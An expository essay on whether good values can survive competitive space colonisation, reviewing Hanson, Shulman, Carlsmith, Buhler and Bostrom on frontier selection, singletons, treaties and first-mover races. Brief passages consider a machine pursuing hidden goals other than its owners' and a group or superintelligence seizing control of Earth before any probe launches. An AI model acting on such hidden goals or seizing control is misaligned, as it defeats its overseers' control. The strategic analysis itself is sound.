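Biologists have observed selection at a moving frontier. Ochocki and Miller (2017), in *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, let bean beetles spread along rows of connected dishes, each containing seven black-eyed peas. Nine populations bred wherever they had walked. In nine others, the experimenters shuffled the beetles among the dishes every generation, keeping the number in each dish the same, so that strong walkers didn't collect at the front. After ten generations, the unshuffled populations had spread 8.9% farther on average. When the experimenters raised descendants of both groups under the same conditions, those from the unshuffled fronts dispersed farther but did not breed faster.

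The beetles started with plenty of genetic variation because the experimenters had mixed ten inbred lines from different parts of the world. Ochocki and Miller thought the change probably came from sorting this existing variation rather than from new mutations. If all probes carried the same error-checked instructions, there would be no such variation to sort.

If that reply is right, the Eudaimonians won't produce expansion-only descendants, but they could still face rivals who were expansion-only from the start. Hanson argued that one or two founders who put winning above everything else could be enough, given sufficient generations of competition. In Shulman's scenario, one of the two civilisations consists entirely of such founders.

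Chance also played a surprisingly large part in the experiment. The speed of spread varied about 41 times as much among the unshuffled populations as among the shuffled ones, and the two slowest populations were unshuffled. Ochocki and Miller suspected that this was because one or two beetles often founded the leading colony and passed on whatever traits they had, good or bad, to everyone behind them in the advance. The frontier in Hanson's model might be broad enough for such accidents to average out. But if a frontier began with only a few successful probes, luck could matter more than a slight difference in speed, as Shulman expected.

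#### Autonomy

Distance makes colonies independent. *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, an essay on whether a government could control interstellar colonies, points out that requiring approval from home for distant decisions would be hard, and that a single lasting failure of control could undo every success. In his 2008 chapter, Hanson placed the crucial period at the point when competitive colonisation first becomes possible. While the home region is growing and inventing quickly, it can send richer and better-equipped expeditions to overrun disobedient colonists. As growth slows, the colonists get too far away for threats or rewards to reach them.

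In Shulman's argument, the founders build their goal into the probe before launch. A colony could then pursue that goal free from outside control, so the argument doesn't require a government that can chase its colonies.

#### Generations

Hanson's argument requires a long series of colonies, each launching the next. In the later chapter he assumed that no seed could reliably and rapidly travel a million light years in one voyage, so the fastest way to go far would be to stop often. The chapter describes our descendants a million years from now, who could have travelled at most a million light years. With stops every 1,000 light years, a lineage could go through hundreds of generations in that time.

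Competition for the whole reachable universe could involve far more generations or far fewer, depending on how often colonists must stop. If they had to stop every 1,000 light years for 10 billion light years, there would be 10 million generations. But Armstrong and Sandberg's probes fly directly from the home system to each target galaxy, so there would be one generation between galaxies and then perhaps a hundred hops to cross each one. Selection would have very few generations in which to turn a small disadvantage into a large one. Shulman's objection that the universe is finite is therefore stronger if probes can cross intergalactic space without stopping.

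Hanson claimed only a 5% or greater chance that the assumptions in his 2008 chapter would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants.

#### From values to speed

Hanson's argument threatens value-seekers only if their values make them slower, because selection acts on what colonists do, whatever their reasons. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), a paper that models expanding civilisations, notes in passing that individual motives are mostly irrelevant to this kind of selection. Selection therefore cannot remove a good motive from agents who behave exactly like their rivals until they leave the frontier.

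In *Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation*, Starling and Forgan (2013) simulated civilisations as parasites or partners of their home planets, scoring each from −1 for the gentlest to +1 for the most exploitative. Exploitative civilisations were more likely to destroy themselves early on. When interstellar travel was impossible, about five times as many civilisations survived at the gentle extreme as at the exploitative one. As the maximum travel speed increased, exploitative civilisations became more successful and eventually dominated.

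But the simulation made speed proportional to exploitation, and only exploitative civilisations could send out colonists. It therefore assumed the connection that Shulman disputes. It also left out colonies founded by other colonies, so it could not show selection building up over generations. Its result supports Hanson only if an agent must be exploitative by nature to be fast. If a value-seeker can exploit its surroundings for a while and then stop, the result doesn't apply.

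### When a colony turns to its own oasis

In the 1998 paper, Hanson expected that if a launch had slowed local growth, the colonists left behind would leave as soon as they could. He reached this result by assuming that they kept the preferences of their ancestors at the edge. But his model allowed colonists to behave differently at different places and times. An agent could race near the front and settle down once it was far behind, without changing its goal. While it was at the front, nobody could tell it apart from an agent that would never settle down.

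The settlers in the "Staying Behind" section of the 2008 chapter behave this way. Hanson did not calculate the best moment for a colony to stop competing at the frontier. A colony that stops too readily loses its place at the front, but the earlier it starts to settle, the more of the neighbouring deserted oases it can fill before anyone else does.

On the rough figures used above, seeds from the main launch take 1,111 years to reach the next oasis, and light takes 1,000. If the old colony waits more than 111 years to launch again, it can't beat those seeds to their destination even at the speed of light. Aiming two stops ahead instead would lose far more seeds, because if one in a trillion survives 1,000 light years, only one in a trillion trillion survives 2,000. On these numbers, an oasis would lose most of its usefulness to the race within a century or two of the main launch, and it could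 then support good lives for billions of years.

Selection acts only weakly against settling, so Hanson expected settlers' behaviour to depend on arbitrary details of how colonists encode and vary their strategies. Shulman's instruction is one such detail, except that the founders write it deliberately. It specifies what each probe does once racing is no longer worthwhile, and selection at the frontier has almost no effect on that behaviour.

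The two positions are therefore much closer than they appear from the 1998 paper alone. Hanson's selection argument still implies a risk to the instruction itself if it changes over many generations, and to any group whose instruction slows it down, if the race goes on long enough. Settling far behind the front does not create either risk.

In his later account, Hanson suggested that intense competition might produce "threads", groups of cooperating colonists stretching from the frontier back along the path they had taken. Members would keep outsiders away and avoid sending their seeds to the same oasis, so better-organised threads would slowly take over more of the frontier. If colonies far to the rear contributed significantly to this effort, a value-seeking group that settled down early would weaken its own advance, so it would have to keep using its oases to support the race for longer.

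## The case that values themselves are a handicap

Shulman measured the handicap of having good values by the weight of one instruction to a probe. In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith worried more broadly that good values may put people at a disadvantage in other ways, even if their machines do exactly what they want.

### A cost that engineering can't remove

Carlsmith distinguishes workers from the values that direct them and from the things valued. If parents hire a guard to protect their sleeping children, the guard does the work, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. Carlsmith expects humans to be wildly uncompetitive as workers once machines can do everything better. Human values could still be competitive, because machines could compete on people's behalf and bring back the resources for them to use.

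Those machines might be harder to direct towards good ends than towards something easy to measure, such as clicks on a website. Carlsmith calls this extra difficulty an alignment tax, then supposes that it has fallen to zero. The owners would still face a second tax, from the content of their values. If they refuse to lie, a perfectly faithful machine also refuses, and they forgo whatever they would have gained by lying. No improvement in the machine would help, since it already does what they want.

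Carlsmith's central example of this second tax is a rival that burns a galaxy to travel 1% faster and can't be bargained with. Postponing good lives doesn't help against such a rival, because the galaxy needed as fuel is also the material for those lives. Carlsmith says he is no expert on the physics, but some people he knows are optimistic because colonists may soon reach a speed that no amount of extra fuel would raise by much.

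### Six more ways to fall behind

Carlsmith lists six other ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail, several of which overlap with Christiano's list. Postponing consumption helps much more with some of them than with others.

He begins with moral constraints. A paperclip maximiser is willing to lie, cheat and steal, and a good agent may not be. Postponement doesn't remove this disadvantage, just as it doesn't remove the one that comes from refusing to dismantle living planets. The size of the disadvantage depends on how often the rule gets in the way. Sending a probe to an empty star requires no lying, so honesty might be almost no disadvantage in open space but a large one on the home planet, where the factions are still manoeuvring over who launches first.

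The winning strategy may also cause harm or risk causing it. The most competitive society might, for example, depend on exploitation or tyranny. Carlsmith doesn't think the success of liberal societies against their rivals rules this out, because a century or so of history is too small a sample of the possible political strategies. A value-seeker can't avoid this harm by postponing good lives. If it tolerates the harm for the sake of what comes later, it can expand as fast as a rival that doesn't mind it, but the result is worse by the value-seeker's own standards. If it won't tolerate the harm, it has to find another strategy, which may be slower.

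A value-seeker may have vulnerable dependants, such as living humans, whom its rival can threaten. Postponement removes most of this handicap at the frontier, because the probes don't have to carry anyone, and a rival can't take the people they are meant to benefit hostage if those people don't exist yet. The population at home still needs protection, but that uses resources far behind the frontier.

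A value-seeking agent must spend resources to keep its successors' values from drifting, while some competitors may not care what their successors value. Postponement makes this handicap worse, because an instruction to be carried out in billions of years has to survive billions of years of copying. An expansion-only agent's descendants could also drift and lose interest in expansion, but they would fall behind the frontier without the others having to do anything. Expansion does not filter out descendants that have forgotten about good lives, so the value-seeking agent has to run its own checks. Shulman replies that error correction lets it do so with few resources.

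If it is easier to persuade people of some values than others, the side with the more persuasive values also gains supporters without having to expand faster than its rivals. Delaying consumption does not affect this advantage. Launching probes that ignore outside messages would help, but it would also rule out Shulman's suggestion that probes wait for later orders from home.

Finally, less reflective or less cautious agents may have an advantage even when they make mistakes by their own standards. One may adopt a strategy that causes a lot of suffering without considering the suffering, though it would object if it did. A reader of Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* added that a race to launch probes early could penalise anyone who wanted to think first. The race could also make it harder to put safeguards in place everywhere before the colonists scattered.

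A civilisation can solve part of this problem by launching now and deciding later what to do with the stars. But it still has to decide beforehand whether to launch and what its probes may do on the way.

Wei Dai raised a related difficulty in the discussion of *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He saw a tension between machines that respect their owners' short-term wishes and machines that compete successfully over the long term, because a machine that respects its owner's mistakes will do worse than one that works out what the owner really wants and plans for that. Christiano replied that by short-term wishes he meant orders more like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" than "start a car company". An owner who gives the first kind of order can keep thinking while the machine competes. Christiano also worried that people might hand their resources to a machine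 that seemed a good idea at the time but had other goals. Those resources would still be used to compete, but from the start they would not serve their owners' values.

### Selection within and between civilisations

The researcher Jim Buhler turned Hanson's argument about the frontier into a general claim, the Grabby Values Selection Thesis. "Grabby" here means inclined to expand and take resources. Some values encourage expansion more than others, so all else equal, we should expect those values to be more common among the civilisations that expand most. An agent that values spreading for its own sake will probably colonise more than one that dislikes causing "space pollution". Buhler considers the thesis trivially true but doesn't know how strong the effect is.

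This selection can happen within a civilisation, where factions with different values compete for influence and those that survive and spread best come to control most of the resources. It can also happen between civilisations, where the more expansionist ones get more territory. Buhler expects selection within a civilisation to matter much more, because it allows far more variation and repeated competition. But if a civilisation permanently fixes its values before this process has had time to work, only competition with other civilisations is left. Shulman's error-corrected probes would be one way to fix values early.

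Buhler gave two reasons to think that selection within a civilisation could be stronger than it looks. The first is that advanced AI might speed it up. The second draws on Hanson's idea that we live in a "dream time", an unusually comfortable period in which people can get by with almost any values and beliefs. Agents struggling to succeed in a civilisation devoted to colonisation probably wouldn't have that freedom.

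One reader guessed that both effects were weak, and extremely weak between civilisations. He thought the people now trying to control advanced AI were more grabby than average, but not drastically so, and that strong selection would need many diverse agents competing for a long time, with the successful ones gaining influence. Buhler agreed that the pressure is fairly weak now, but thought this was because the race for space hasn't begun. To show what might happen later, he imagined a civilisation with two groups: "pure grabbers", who value expansion more or less for its own sake, and "safe grabbers", who want to expand only if they can do it safely. If the groups race separately, he expects the pure grabbers to win. If the safe grabbers join the pure grabbers' project to make it safer, they slow it down, and the project gradually gets rid of all but the few who don't push very hard for safety.

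Both outcomes depend on caution being a net disadvantage. It might not be at first, when mistakes can destroy a whole civilisation. In Starling and Forgan's simulation, exploitative civilisations were more likely to wreck themselves early on. Over intergalactic distances, scruples might leave a civilisation with fewer resources but hardly slow it down. Another reader pointed out that with a good enough engine (he suggested one powered by small black holes), even mildly grabby civilisations would spread at nearly the speed of light, roughly as fast as extremely grabby ones.

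A more hopeful possibility is that advanced agents converge on whatever is morally right. A reader who cited the physicist David Deutsch argued that long-term expansion requires steady growth in knowledge, which requires tolerance and openness to criticism, and that a society with those habits would make moral progress too. Carlsmith doubts this convergence even if there are moral truths to discover. He imagines a branch of mathematics in which being wrong makes you more powerful. Selection for power would generally favour minds that are good at mathematics, but enough of it would produce minds with a blind spot for that branch. The same could happen to morality if ignoring a moral truth brought an advantage.

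### The price of minding harm

Buhler applied the thesis to concern about suffering, which he thought especially likely to lose out. He imagined people with "humane values", who consider pleasure good and suffering bad, competing for territory with "positive utilitarians", who consider pleasure good but nothing bad.

If the humane group pursued as much value as it could and ignored side effects, it would expect to cause *x* units of suffering for every 10 units of value, where one unit of value makes up for one unit of suffering. Buhler calls *x*/10 the group's disvalue penalty. The positive utilitarians' penalty is 0 however much suffering they cause, because they don't count suffering.

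He left *x* open. Suppose it is 2 and unrestrained expansion would create 1,000 units of value. The humane group subtracts 200 units of suffering and gets 800, while the positive utilitarians count the full 1,000. Now suppose a more careful plan would reach 10% less territory but cause only 0.5 units of suffering for every 10 of value. The humane group would get 900 − 45 = 855, so it prefers the careful plan. The positive utilitarians would drop from 1,000 to 900 and see no benefit. The humane group therefore chooses to colonise less.

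With the same numbers, the group would give up less than 20% of the territory even for a plan that prevented all the suffering, because 800 units of value with no suffering are no better than 1,000 with 200 units of suffering. In general, the largest share the group would sacrifice equals its disvalue penalty. An agent that can accept small harms now for larger gains later won't necessarily keep falling further behind, provided it can foresee how much territory it will lose by being cautious.

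This limit assumes that lost territory is worth nothing to the humane group. That would be about right if an expansion-only agent took it, but the positive utilitarians would fill it with pleasure. If they caused suffering at the same rate, each 10 units of value they created would be worth 8 to a humane group that cared about welfare regardless of who produced it. The group would have less reason to race them and could lose most of the territory without losing most of what it valued. Buhler's example is therefore better evidence that concern about suffering would become rare than that good lives would become rare.

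#### Why not prevent the suffering later?

Buhler recognised that the humane group could try Shulman's strategy of colonising first and pursuing its own aims afterwards. He agreed that the group could leave some problems for later, such as how to create happy minds without incidental suffering, but he thought other kinds of prevention couldn't wait.

One possible handicap is the need to prevent suffering in the programs that run the colonisation. Shulman thought that probes would involve little suffering because they contain little computation. Settling a star would involve more, but it could be brief. If it took 50 years and the star then supported good lives for a billion years, settlement would take up about one part in 20 million of the total time. Even if the workers were as numerous as the later inhabitants and suffered as intensely as those inhabitants flourished, their suffering would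 offset only about that fraction of the later value. An agent that weighed harms against benefits would hardly slow down to prevent it. The offset would be large only if the suffering continued long after settlement, or if the agent gave suffering much more weight than happiness.

A mistake in the probes' goals could do far more damage. Minds that suffer may be quite similar to minds that flourish, so a small error in the instruction, or sabotage, might produce the opposite of what the founders wanted. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an error fills the whole territory with suffering instead of an equal amount of happiness. The positive utilitarians would lose 1% of their expected value. The humane group would lose 2%, because it counts the suffering as well as the lost happiness. It therefore has twice as much reason to delay the launch for more checks, and even more if it regards intense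 suffering as worse than happiness is good.

Conflict with other colonists also causes suffering, and an agent has to prepare for it before meeting them. This preparation again takes time or resources that could have gone to expansion.

Buhler's last two reasons concern people's attitudes. Many people who care a lot about suffering doubt that colonising space would be good, so selection against that doubt would tend to remove concern for suffering too. They may also feel more responsible for suffering they cause than for suffering they fail to prevent. Someone who feels this way might give up half of the universe to avoid causing harm, even if the people who took it would cause more, so the 20% limit doesn't apply to them.

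#### When there is another route

Whether concern for suffering slows anyone down also depends on the alternatives. One of Buhler's readers imagined that a civilisation could reach the most advanced technology only by covering half of its planets with computer chips. Civilisations that hated the idea would refuse, and others would eventually conquer or destroy them. If there were several routes to the same technology, the civilisations that refused could take another. Similarly, agents that refuse to use programs that suffer would be at a severe disadvantage if there were no substitute, but at almost none if a harmless program worked nearly as well, and nobody knows which is the case.

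Another reader suggested that the agents who minded suffering most might win by triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. The collapse would spread outwards and destroy everything in its path, and nobody could stop it. Buhler said he knew too little about the physics to judge, but that selection for agents willing to do this seemed more complicated and fragile than selection for expansion. Vacuum decay would also defeat the aims of value-seekers that wanted good lives to exist, since it would leave none.

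### What a scruple about workers would cost

Most of these handicaps are hard to measure, but the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave a numerical example. *The ants and the grasshopper* (Ngo, 2023) retells Aesop's fable several times. In the later versions, the ants are colonists who must expand as fast as they can, and the grasshopper is the last remnant of humans who spent their resources on laughter and love. They finally agree to a trade in which the ants use the grasshopper's energy and search its mind for shortcuts that might improve their probes. In return, the ants store a compressed copy of the mind, to run once the expansion has reached its physical limits.

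In the discussion under the story, a reader cited Hanson's paper as proof that the swiftest win. Ngo half agreed, but he wasn't sure the reachable universe is big enough for small departures from the best strategy to make much difference to what each side controls. He also thought that kindness is less of a handicap in a race than in direct competition. An altruistic probe competing directly with others would have to work out when they were exploiting it, while they looked for ways to fool it, and the whole system would become unwieldy. A probe racing to an empty star could instead accept a fixed loss of efficiency, such as 1% from using only non-conscious workers when it colonises a solar system.

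A 1% loss of efficiency is much less than a 1% loss of speed. In the earlier example based on Hanson's model, a colony doubles its resources every year and launches after 50 years. If the scruple about workers reduced the colony's final stock of resources by 1%, the colony could make up the loss by waiting about five days longer. If the scruple instead made its resources grow 1% more slowly throughout the stay, the colony would have to wait about six months longer.

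| Handicap | Delay per generation | Distance behind after 10 billion light years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% fewer resources at launch | 5 days | 125,000 light years |
| 1% slower growth | 6 months | 4.4 million light years |
| 1% lower frontier speed | 12 years | 100 million light years |

The smallest of these gaps is slightly more than the width of our galaxy, and the largest is 800 times as large. Shulman expected the weight of an instruction to produce a gap of less than a hundredth of a light year, which is far smaller than any of these. As before, longer flights between stops would shrink the first two gaps.

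Postponement can't remove this handicap, but an agent could give up the scruple that causes it. It might use conscious workers and treat them decently, or accept some bad lives during the short settlement phase for the sake of good ones later. Only an agent with an absolute rule against such compromises would have to accept the loss however large it was.

Refusing to create conscious workers may not put an agent at a disadvantage. In his talk, Carlsmith feared that intense competition would eliminate consciousness because unconscious workers are more efficient. If they are, an agent that refused to create conscious workers might move slightly faster than one that wanted its workers to enjoy their lives.

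### Choosing the rival

During the questions after the talk, someone objected that failures of strategy-stealing could favour either side, since a bad agent might also have rules it won't break or dependants it must protect. Carlsmith accepted this and called his method "a little cheat-sy", because he could search through every possible value system for one that beats yours. The expansion-only agent is an extreme product of that search. He designed it to want the very thing that others would hope to avoid by cooperating. Good values would almost certainly be at a disadvantage against some possible rival, so finding one imaginary rival that beats them proves little about the rivals that will actually exist.

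Carlsmith saw this as a reason for hope, since whatever process produces real competitors may never produce the one that agents with good values can't match. He also doubted that competitiveness is a single scale with one best strategy. A shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land. In space, an agent that is unbeatable at the frontier might be poor at holding the territory behind it.

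However, expansion-only agents could develop gradually. One questioner observed that no complete expansion-only agents exist today and that the first ones would be halfway cases. Carlsmith replied that there may still be a gradient leading towards them. People seek money or power for the sake of other things, and some come to want them for their own sake. If each step in that direction makes an agent slightly more competitive, selection could turn ordinary agents into something close to expansion-only agents, unless copying is as faithful as Shulman expects.

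Some of the disagreement may be about the word "values". Another of Carlsmith's readers pointed out that it can mean the habits that help something survive and spread, as with animals and traditional cultures, or goals that may have nothing to do with survival, as with utilitarians and paperclip maximisers. Strategy-stealing is easy to believe in if values are goals, because an agent can change all of its habits and keep its goal. But if honesty or kindness to workers is valuable in itself, a value-seeker that copies an expansion-only agent's habits for ten billion years gives up some of what it wanted even if it wins.

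## The case for restraining the competition

If a value-seeker must give up much of what it values to match an expansion-only rival, it may do better to stop the contest. Christiano noted that a majority able to stop a harmful minority does not need to copy it. Supporters of restraint go further and think value will survive only if someone prevents or limits the competition before colonisation begins.

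The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) set out this view in *The Future of Human Evolution*, in response to what he called the Panglossian view that evolution has produced minds and culture and will go on improving things. He argued that our evolutionary past would look like a success to us however unlikely that success was, because planets where life died out early have no observers. He added that even if past progress was inevitable, it might not continue.

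### How selection could remove what matters

Bostrom described two ways for a society to become more capable while losing everything of value. The first begins with uploads, human minds copied into computers by scanning brains. Uploads find it efficient to outsource their thinking to modules, one for arithmetic, another for language and eventually one to make their decisions. Those who prefer to do their own thinking enjoy it, but they are less productive and gradually lose out. The result might be a rich and brilliant society with nobody conscious in it. Bostrom doesn't mind machines replacing biological humans, provided that the machines are conscious.

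In the second scenario, minds stay conscious but stop doing anything for its own sake. Love, jokes, games and art come from dispositions that helped our ancestors reproduce. The fittest future worker might work without a break to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Bostrom considered whether play and art might survive as a way of showing off, like a peacock's tail, but was sceptical.

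People can live as they like today partly because they reproduce slowly and few of them want as many descendants as possible. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and Bostrom thought their population might double within days. Suppose that uploads without leisure leave 1% more copies per generation than the rest, and that a generation lasts three days. If they start as one in a million, they will outnumber the others by more than 400 to one after 2,000 generations, or about 16 years.

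This is a problem for Shulman's reply on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2012). He argued that colonists would go through too few generations, with too few copying errors, for selection to have much effect. That may be true of colonisation between galaxies, but selection among uploads could finish before the first probe launched, and there might then be no Eudaimonians left to write the probe's instructions.

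Unlike Shulman's locusts, Bostrom's efficient competitors don't have to want expansion for its own sake, but they have the same effect on everyone else's resources. Bostrom compared them to a fire consuming space, sunlight and matter that others could have used for something meaningful. He would count that lost opportunity as a disaster even if the value-seekers survived. Strictly enforced property rights might protect what the value-seekers already owned, but the faster agents would reach most of the unclaimed stars first.

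### Why a ban is not enough

Bostrom saw two possible remedies: stop the harmful agents from arising, or change society so that value-seekers are the ones who prosper.

Bostrom thought the first would not be enough on its own. Error-correcting codes could almost eliminate copying mistakes, but new motives can also arise when minds learn, grow up or combine modules in untried ways. Preventing that might require a static society with no experiments or self-improvement. Also, some people alive today would happily copy themselves as often as they could and give up leisure to do it. He could see no way to remove them that was both practical and ethical.

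As a second remedy, a society could tax outsourced thinking and subsidise minds that still enjoy their lives, which would limit outsourcing to the tasks where it pays best. The society wouldn't have to eliminate every other kind of agent. If property-owning robots without consciousness reduced the value-seekers' share of the economy from 100% to 60% but doubled the size of the economy, the value-seekers would end up with a fifth more than before.

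Bostrom doubted that voluntary spending by value-seekers would be enough to support good lives without a tax. More productive agents might rob the value-seekers or influence governments to change the law. Some value-seekers would become pure competitors over time, and unless as many changed back, the number of value-seekers would shrink. Finally, even if a million people all wanted good lives to exist in the distant future, each might leave the others to pay for them.

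A single country can't solve the problem with such taxes, because they make it less productive than a neighbour that doesn't impose them. Selection then acts on countries instead of individuals. A country that foresaw this might abandon the policy before anyone overtook it. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton, a single decision-making order with no outside competitors, could keep the policy indefinitely.

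### What a singleton would have to control

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as something that can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that quietly enforces a few rules. A singleton could also exist without a government, if every advanced culture came to hold the same values or if enough agents followed a moral code that favoured others who followed it.

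A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach, so the restraint has to come before colonisation. Bostrom suggested that a singleton could delay wide-ranging colonisation until it knew how to keep control of its colonists. Ord estimated that waiting a thousand years would lose only about one part in five million of the affectable universe, provided that nobody else was colonising it in the meantime.

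Distance would still prevent the singleton from policing its colonies in the ordinary way. Bostrom proposed giving every colonist a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws and to pass that desire on. As technology improved, the law would require stricter checks on each new generation, so that the chance of a defection approached zero. If the singleton settled 10^22 stars and wanted at most a 1% chance of any defection, the chance at each star could be no more than one in 10^24. It could tolerate more defections if neighbouring colonies could contain them.

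A singleton might also emerge from war. Bostrom imagined that advanced agents could inspect each other's minds and commit permanently to an alliance. Some value-seekers might strike a good bargain with the eventual winners and remain safe afterwards. He thought it better to establish a common order without fighting a war first.

### What an agreement can achieve

Agents who want resources to make something could settle for much less than a singleton's full powers. Two civilisations might divide the sky between them and promise not to cross the border. Extra speed would then gain them no territory, so both could launch more slowly and use fewer resources.

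The shares don't have to be equal. Suppose the stronger side would take 70% of the universe in a race, and each side would burn a fifth of what it took. The stronger side would end up with 56% and the weaker with 24%. The other 20% would be wasted, so both sides gain from any division that avoids the race and gives the stronger side between 56% and 76%.

A border would probably be easier to enforce than a speed limit, because a civilisation that violated it would have to settle stars in the other's region, near its colonies. A civilisation could break a speed limit at the far edge of its own territory, where the other side might never see it. Both treaties still depend on founders who can bind their descendants.

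An expansion-only agent still has nothing to gain from either treaty. It might sign while weak to avoid destruction, then break the treaty once it was strong enough. The other agents would need either to see its real motives or to keep enough power to enforce the treaty.

An audience member at Carlsmith's talk suggested that everyone else could agree to allow all values except expansion for its own sake. Carlsmith said this would help if expansion-only agents were the only rivals that agents with good values couldn't match. He thinks they are the most worrying case, but he wants to check the other handicaps on his list before relying on such a narrow ban.

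### The restraints and their dangers

For rivals that won't bargain, Carlsmith sees two options. Someone must make sure that they never come into being, or that they never grow powerful enough to matter. The restraints he mentions include:

- a ban on creating agents with expansion-only values
- enforced limits on colonising space
- limits on reproduction and economic growth
- limits on technological progress
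- limits on military power.

The ban is much narrower than the other restraints, but it is harder to enforce. An inspector would have to examine each probe's goals before launch, because agents' behaviour at the frontier won't reveal which of them mean to stop expanding. Limits on launches or weapons require less knowledge of agents' goals, but they also restrict the value-seekers they are meant to protect.

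Carlsmith isn't sure that effective restraint is possible. Those imposing it would need great foresight to control conflicts inside the system and cope with changes outside it. They would also have to prevent harmful changes in values while leaving room for people to learn and reconsider. Competition takes place at many levels, and he doesn't know whether they would have to suppress it at all of them or what that would mean.

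Carlsmith is also not sure that such control would be desirable. People who argue for more control usually picture their favourite version of it, and that may not be the one they get. He worries about totalitarian rule, incompetence and stagnation. An order protected from competition could, like guilds and monopolies, keep newcomers out while doing the job badly itself. It might impose one culture on everybody and end discovery and experiment. He compares those who would suppress every possible rival to Cronus, who in Greek myth ate his children because a prophecy said that one of them would overthrow him.

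Bostrom argued that such mistakes could last because a bad singleton has no outside world to correct it. When a country adopts a ruinous economic system today, its neighbours overtake it, some of its people leave, better methods arrive from abroad, and reformers can point to more successful societies. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton could protect itself by keeping a variety of societies within its borders. He also warned that trying to create a singleton by force could be dangerous when several powers are able to resist.

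Some of this control might be necessary anyway. Carlsmith notes that people may want to stop sadists from creating minds to torture, or to restrict weapons that could destroy everything. One of his readers added that if vacuum decay is possible, someone may have to police every region where an agent could trigger it. A society that had already accepted this much surveillance would have less to lose by also forbidding expansion-only probes.

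Restraint at home could also leave a civilisation helpless against alien expansion-only agents. When a questioner raised this, Carlsmith agreed that the restrained civilisation would lose or get drawn into an arms race, though he guesses that life is too rare for anyone else to be near enough to matter. The danger is greatest if restraint means expanding slowly. But a singleton could forbid its members to compete with each other and still send its probes out at full speed.

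### What an expansion-only world might contain

The case for taking these risks depends on how bad an expansion-only world would be. People usually fear that it would be worth nothing or full of suffering. Carlsmith thinks it may be better than that, and he considers several good things that might survive.

Consciousness perhaps has the best chance of surviving the competition. Nobody knows what produces it, but it may come with any mind sophisticated enough to model itself and its surroundings. If so, powerful expansion-only agents would be conscious whether or not consciousness helped them spread.

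Knowledge might also survive, since these agents would keep trying to become more intelligent. A questioner objected that a superintelligence could release a mindless blight in each galaxy. Carlsmith granted this was possible, but thought a blight would do badly if it met clever opponents or new problems. Knowledge is therefore safer in an expansion-only world that still has rivals than in one where a single replicator has won.

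Carlsmith is less hopeful about the rest. Agents might cooperate when it benefited them, but that gives them no reason to be kind to the weak. They might feel pleasure when they got what they wanted, though he finds this harder to believe. Gazelles evolved to be beautiful without anyone intending it, but missiles aren't especially beautiful, and factories are only "okay". Constant competition could produce a changing variety of life, which would at least be less monotonous than a universe of paperclips. It could equally lead to one best design being repeated everywhere.

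Carlsmith's main reason for doubt is that two things that usually go together tend to separate under strong selection for only one of them. Friendship may make a team more effective today, but sufficiently intense competition would preserve only the part of friendship that makes the team effective. Another questioner wondered whether such a world might contain valuable things that humans have never thought of. Carlsmith replied that any specific thing is unlikely to turn up by accident.

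Another member of the audience pointed out that markets are competitive yet reward people for giving others what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets serve whoever can pay, so unconscious agents that wanted staples and paperclips could trade efficiently without making anyone better off.

Competition could also reduce the total amount of happiness. If probes have as little room for suffering as Shulman expected, they have little room for happiness either. If a colony burns a star to expand faster, that star can't go on to support minds for billions of years, even if the colonists enjoy themselves while they burn it.

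### How much risk restraint is worth

Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably need a good deal of restraint, at least on expansion-only agents, despite the dangers. One of his readers thought he had overstated the problem, guessing that space warfare was about 80% likely to favour defenders, which would let value-seekers keep what they had settled. On that estimate, leaving expansion-only agents alone would lose perhaps 20% of the future's expected value.

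This guess sets a rough limit on how much danger a restraint may bring. Count the best future as 1 and suppose that restraint either works or ends in permanent tyranny. If the tyranny is worth nothing, restraint is worthwhile only when the chance of tyranny is below 20%. The limit changes with the other assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Highest acceptable chance of tyranny |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
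| An expansion-only world is worth a quarter of the best future | 15% |
| Restraint has only an even chance of preventing that world | 10% |
| Tyranny is as bad as the best future is good | 10% |
| Tyranny is worth half of the best future | 40% |

Each row changes only one assumption, and the second treats the reader's 20% as the chance of losing everything. All the inputs are guesses, but the rows show that a narrow restraint, such as inspecting probes before launch, could be worth having even when a world dictatorship was not. The reader also favoured serious precautions if space warfare turned out not to favour defenders, or while nobody knew whether it did.

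### Winning before the race begins

Another argument is that the contest may end without a standing world authority, before any probe leaves for the stars. In this account, groups compete first for control of Earth, then for the sun's energy, and finally for the galaxy. A group could win the first stage with advanced AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody did, they would next compete to build a swarm of solar collectors like the one Armstrong and Sandberg described. There would be a race to the stars only if several powers came through both stages.

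The lead matters because the machines that build the swarm also build more machines. If industry in space doubles every five years, a group that starts a year early is only 15% ahead. If it doubles every year, the group has twice as much industry as its rival, and if it doubles every month, 4,096 times as much. In the notes to one of its podcasts, the research organisation Forethought lists other advantages of going first: the best of the scarce orbital slots, more chances to learn from mistakes, better space robots and a stock of material that the pioneer doesn't have to launch from Earth.

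The leader might then use its energy to destroy its rival's equipment or stop its launches. A rival that tried to skip the second stage and go directly to another star would be at a disadvantage, because the leader could interfere with any lasers it used to push its craft, and the journey might take a century by rocket.

Critics of the argument doubt that such a lead would arise. Anyone able to build self-replicating factories in space could also build them on Earth, and everyone with that ability would start at once. Waiting even a year would be like a modern country deciding not to grow for a century. There may also be so much room for growth on Earth that one power dominates before space industry matters. And a superintelligence on Earth might outwit a rival with far more energy.

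A swarm would probably also be hard to build in secret. Current asteroid mining is a very long way from a self-replicating factory in deep space, and closing that gap would probably take a programme larger than Apollo. This weakens the version of the argument in which a company passes off its early collectors as part of an asteroid mine until nobody can catch up. Even the first power to build a swarm might not keep its advantage for ever, because radiation would keep damaging the equipment.

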